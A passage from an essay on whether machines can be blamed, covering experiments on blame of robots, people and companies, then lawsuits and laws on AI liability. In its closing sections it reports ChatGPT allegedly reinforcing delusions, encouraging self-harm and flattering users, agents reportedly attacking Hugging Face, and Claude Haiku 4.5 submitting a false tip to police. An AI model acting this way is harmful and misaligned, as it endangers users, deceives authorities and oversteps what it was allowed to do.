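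The answers about mental capacities fell into two groups. The researchers called one "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, and the other "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and morality. The table shows how each group correlated with two of the personal judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

| Judgement | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
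|---|---|---|
| **Deserves punishment for causing a death** | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| **Would be painful to harm** | 0.26 | 0.85 |

People seemed to base punishment much more on what a character could do than on what it could feel. They rated God high in agency and low in experience. This suggests that the consciousness requirement is less obvious to most people than its defenders think. However, the study used only 13 characters and counted "morality" as part of agency, so some link between agency and punishment was likely from the start. In Shepherd's experiment, people blamed a humanoid machine considerably less when they read that it had no consciousness.

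Stuart and Kneer compared a robot directly with a person and a company. Each of their 513 American participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers, or the season is dry and many people become seriously ill.

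Knowledge affected blame far more than anything else. The company received about as much blame as the employee. The robot received less than either when people fell ill, but participants judged its action just as wrong. The researchers had expected people to say that a robot "knows" things only as a figure of speech. But when offered more cautious wording, such as that the robot "had information", participants did not prefer it for the robot any more than for the employee.

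Oddly, a robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain saved everyone. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm actually occurs, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people do the opposite of what Véliz fears. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant for robots that didn't know about the pollution.

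Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, looked for the shift in blame more directly. They told 347 people about a robot that uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater, and then asked about both the robot and the company that owned it. There were three kinds of robot:

- **The unsophisticated robot** has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health.
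- **The semi-sophisticated robot** also has those two concepts, and it can form and test ideas about what people are thinking.
- **The sophisticated robot** also has something like emotions. For example, it learns about "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

Participants blamed the unsophisticated robot much less than the other two. The emotion-like states made no difference to how much they blamed the robot. The unsophisticated robot closely resembles version B of the hospital controller, so these results are roughly what Semler's account of moral agency would predict. But the story is not quite coherent, because it is hard to see how a robot with no concept of pollution could be aware of a risk of it.

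The evidence that blame moved from the company to the robot is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People judged the company less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when it used one of the more capable robots. They also blamed the company less, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055, against a threshold of 0.05). Participants may also have blamed the company less without shifting any blame to the robot, because it is more reckless to let a robot choose fertilisers if it has no idea what human health is. A company that uses a better robot therefore deserves less blame for its choice, whoever else is to blame.

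People sometimes blame robots more than they blame humans. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants judged a robot or a human that gave advice in a moral dilemma. When the advice was to do nothing, the average blame was 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. When the advice was to act, it was 4.2 for the robot and 3.3 for the human.

The participants in the 2021 studies answered before ChatGPT existed, and most had probably never talked with a machine that could argue about ethics. People who use one every day may judge differently.

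In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine studies, with about 3,900 people in total, on what people expect of a more capable machine. In one, 695 British adults read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, which experts had rated extremely high or very low in intelligence or morality. People expected the highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or the AI. In another study, with 739 people, a breakthrough suddenly made the agent far more intelligent. People then rated it as more moral, and the increase was larger for the AI than for the human.

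Myers and Everett then defined intelligence more narrowly, as skill at achieving one's goals. People still expected an intelligent agent to know more about right and wrong and to care more about doing right. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine's intelligence does not guarantee this. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to be better aligned with human moral judgements at present, but they attribute this to how companies train the models. People may therefore be right about today's models for the wrong reason. In some of the studies, people also expected the more intelligent AI to be more dangerous, so they were not simply naive.

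These studies did not measure blame, but they suggest why someone might blame a machine too quickly, since a person who assumes that a clever machine must care about right and wrong will see its crimes as a betrayal. Myers and Everett also mention experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues (2025), in which a robot's apparent competence affected how people judged its decisions.

Surveys cannot show whether a machine deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge this, but point out that blaming machines could acquire legal and moral significance if enough people do it. A majority can be wrong about guilt, and a crowd in 1457 might well have thought that the sow of Savigny deserved to hang. Experiments are better evidence about Véliz's worry, because it is a prediction about how people will behave, but so far they support it only weakly.

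### Whom people hold to account now

In practice, people seek redress from the companies. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in separate cases. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the allegations include ChatGPT reinforcing delusions and sometimes encouraging users to harm themselves or others. A person who did this would be wicked, but the states blame OpenAI rather than the chatbot. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable, making it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and misleading people about its safety.

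The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that they share human values. OpenAI replied that it has introduced parental controls and other protections for young people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the company believes no system is perfect. That is fair to say of any product, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT was as safe as OpenAI could reasonably have made it.

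*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Marc Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims about children's safety on social media. Hardly anybody thinks a social media feed is a moral agent, and the states could take a similar approach to ChatGPT without deciding whether it is one.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This allegation directly challenges the reasoning behind the responsibility gap. OpenAI may not have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but if it could foresee an attack of that kind, it had the control that Matthias thinks the makers of learning machines lack.

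People reacted similarly to a much smaller incident. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A model could hardly be held responsible for that delay.

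The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer, and it was not law in early December. Liability under such a rule would not mean that the developer was morally to blame, but it would fill much of the gap that worried Matthias, at least for compensation, because a victim would not need to show that the developer intended the harm.

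Some states have also ruled out treating the machine as a defendant. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and Utah passed one in 2024 that denies it to artificial intelligence, plants, bodies of water and the weather. Neither law settles whether a machine could be morally to blame. Companies are legal persons in both states, yet philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be morally guilty. But the laws do make it harder for developers to shift blame onto a machine, because a developer cannot have its AI agent recognised as a separate legal person with no money and leave the victims to sue it. A developer could still try to do this with a shell company.
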